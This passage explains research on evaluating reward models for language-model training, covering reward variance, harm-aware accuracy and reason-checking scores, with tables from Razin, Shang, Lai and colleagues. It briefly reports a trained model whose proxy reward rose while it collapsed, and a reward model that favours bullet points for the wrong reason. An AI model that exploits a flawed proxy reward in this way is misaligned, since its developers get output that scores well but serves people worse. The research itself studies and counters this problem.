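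A comparison by Lai and colleagues shows that accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a reward model. They used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing between answers. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. The language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though its training reward rose steadily.

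### Correct rankings with too little difference between scores

These failures occur partly because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the proxy scores over the current language model's answers to a prompt. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce.

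Low reward variance slows training because the gradient for each answer's logit is the answer's probability times its advantage. If all the likely answers score close to the average, every gradient is small. The table compares two more reward models for the three-answer example, using exact policy gradient training without normalisation.

| | Reward model C | Reward model D |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best answer | 0.02 | −1 |
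| Score of the mediocre answer | 0.01 | 1 |
| Score of the bad answer | 0 | −0.9 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 33% |
| Starting reward variance | 0.00003 | 0.91 |
| Time for the average true reward to reach 0.5 | about 400 | about 2 |

Reward model D ranks the best answer last, yet it raises the true reward about 200 times as fast as reward model C because it clearly separates the two common answers. In the long run C is better because it leads to the best answer, while D leads to the mediocre one, which has a true reward of 0.8.

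Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound. Let V be the average starting reward variance over the training prompts. The time until the expected reward on any prompt rises by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3).

This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the proxy is. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times larger. The constant depends on the required gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. Earlier work showed that the gradient shrinks with the variance, but a small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink too.

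Two further theorems cover the case in which each answer has its own logit. The first is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while another with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of answers makes it fast. The less accurate model scores a single good answer much higher than all the others, and training with it takes time at most proportional to 1 over that answer's starting probability.

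According to the second theorem, the best reward model depends on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every language model. For example, suppose two answers are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A language model that often gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the other.

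Part of the problem is the scale of the scores. Multiplying reward model C's scores by 100 would cut its time from about 400 to about 4, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have a similar effect. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it uses most of its range to separate answers that the language model rarely gives.

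### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying what share of the comparisons were between the language model's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these six models and ArmoRM.

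| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from own answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from own answers for half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

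They trained the language model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models did better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

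After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy, and −0.40 with accuracy alone. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They acknowledge that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

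### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues keep the idea of counting wrong rankings but leave out some that are unlikely to do harm. For each prompt, they estimate the language model's average proxy score from ten sampled answers. Their harm-aware accuracy counts a prompt as correct if

highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the preferred answer, average score).

Ordinary accuracy uses the same condition without the average. When the average is included, a wrong ranking does not count against the reward model if every rejected answer scores below the average. Training generally makes such answers less likely, so the error is usually benign, and it may be beneficial if the preferred answer is only mediocre.

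In the first example of this section, reward model A gives the bad answer −1, which is below its average score of −0.9. Harm-aware accuracy therefore doesn't count the model's one mistake, and is 100%. Reward model B gives the bad answer 0.9, which is above both its score for the mediocre answer and its average score of 0.855, so its harm-aware accuracy stays at 67%.

The measure can also fail to count a harmful error. Suppose a reward model scores the best answer at −1, the mediocre one at 0.8 and the bad one at −0.9. The best and bad answers both score below the average of −0.055, so ranking the bad one above the best one doesn't count as a mistake, even though training will eliminate the best answer. Comparing the best answer with the mediocre one would reveal the problem, but the data may not include that comparison.

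A weighted version gives less weight to prompts whose answers the language model is unlikely to produce, since errors on rare answers tend to matter less. The weight is proportional to the product of p(y)^(1/length) over the answers in the comparison, where p(y) is the probability of answer y and length is its number of tokens. The root keeps long answers from getting almost no weight just because they are long, but it also removes most of the difference between rare and common answers. If two answers of 200 tokens have typical token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the first is about 10⁶⁰ times as likely as the second, but its factor in the weight is only twice as large.

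### A test with 13 reward models

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO for two passes through about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. They measured how well each kind of accuracy predicted the gain in true reward, and what a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. They call this loss the selection regret:

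100 × (largest gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / largest gain.

The correlations and regrets below follow from the gains and accuracies that they published.

| Language model | Rank correlation, ordinary | Rank correlation, harm-aware | Selection regret, ordinary | Selection regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
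| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy, unlike ordinary accuracy, ranks the best reward model first for both Llama models. For OLMo it ranks a worse one first, but only by a single prompt out of 500. For Qwen the two measures are almost the same. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction training, so its average answer probably scores too low for many mistakes to count as harmless. Weighting by probability did not help consistently.

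These correlations are all weak. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and all of these are well below that. The evidence for an improvement is therefore suggestive at best, although Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another set of prompts and another true reward.

The right choice of reward model depends heavily on the language model being trained. The small reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had the sixth-highest ordinary accuracy (82.8%) and produced the largest gain for OLMo (0.28), but it lowered the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.9. When a GPT model compared the Llama model's answers from before and after training, it preferred the later ones only 0.9% of the time. Neither kind of accuracy clearly predicted this failure. The same reward model also did very badly with Qwen, while the other 12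 all produced gains between 2.0 and 2.3, so avoiding it mattered far more for Qwen than finding the best of the others.

### Judges, prompts and rankings

The "true" reward in these tests is itself a reward model, and the choice of that model affects which candidates rank highest. For the smaller Llama model, with ArmoRM as the true reward, five reward models from the Skywork-V2 family ranked fifth to ninth by the gains they produced. When Shang and colleagues used a sixth model from that family as the true reward, the same five ranked first to fifth. A reward model may give high scores to the same answers as related reward models do, whether or not people would like those answers.

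Benchmark prompts also differ from training prompts. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, it correlated negatively with the gain in true reward and led to high regret. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy there, at 39%, but produced the second-largest gain for both the larger Llama model and OLMo. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts. Using answers from the language model being trained did not consistently improve the prediction in their tests.

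Shang and colleagues suspect that measures based only on rankings can improve only so far, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. When the number of annotator comparisons was fixed, using more answers per prompt had no clear advantage for PPO.

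Lai and colleagues get more information from each comparison by checking the explanations that some reward models give for their choices. Their score counts a ranking as correct only if the stated reasons match those in a reference explanation, usually written by Gemini-3-Pro. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. One such error is choosing a comforting reply because it uses bullet points, which would teach a language model trained on that reward to add them.

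Across the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, this score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the trained language models, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. They tested only a few reward models, including some they had trained to give matching reasons, so the correlation may be lower for reward models developed elsewhere.
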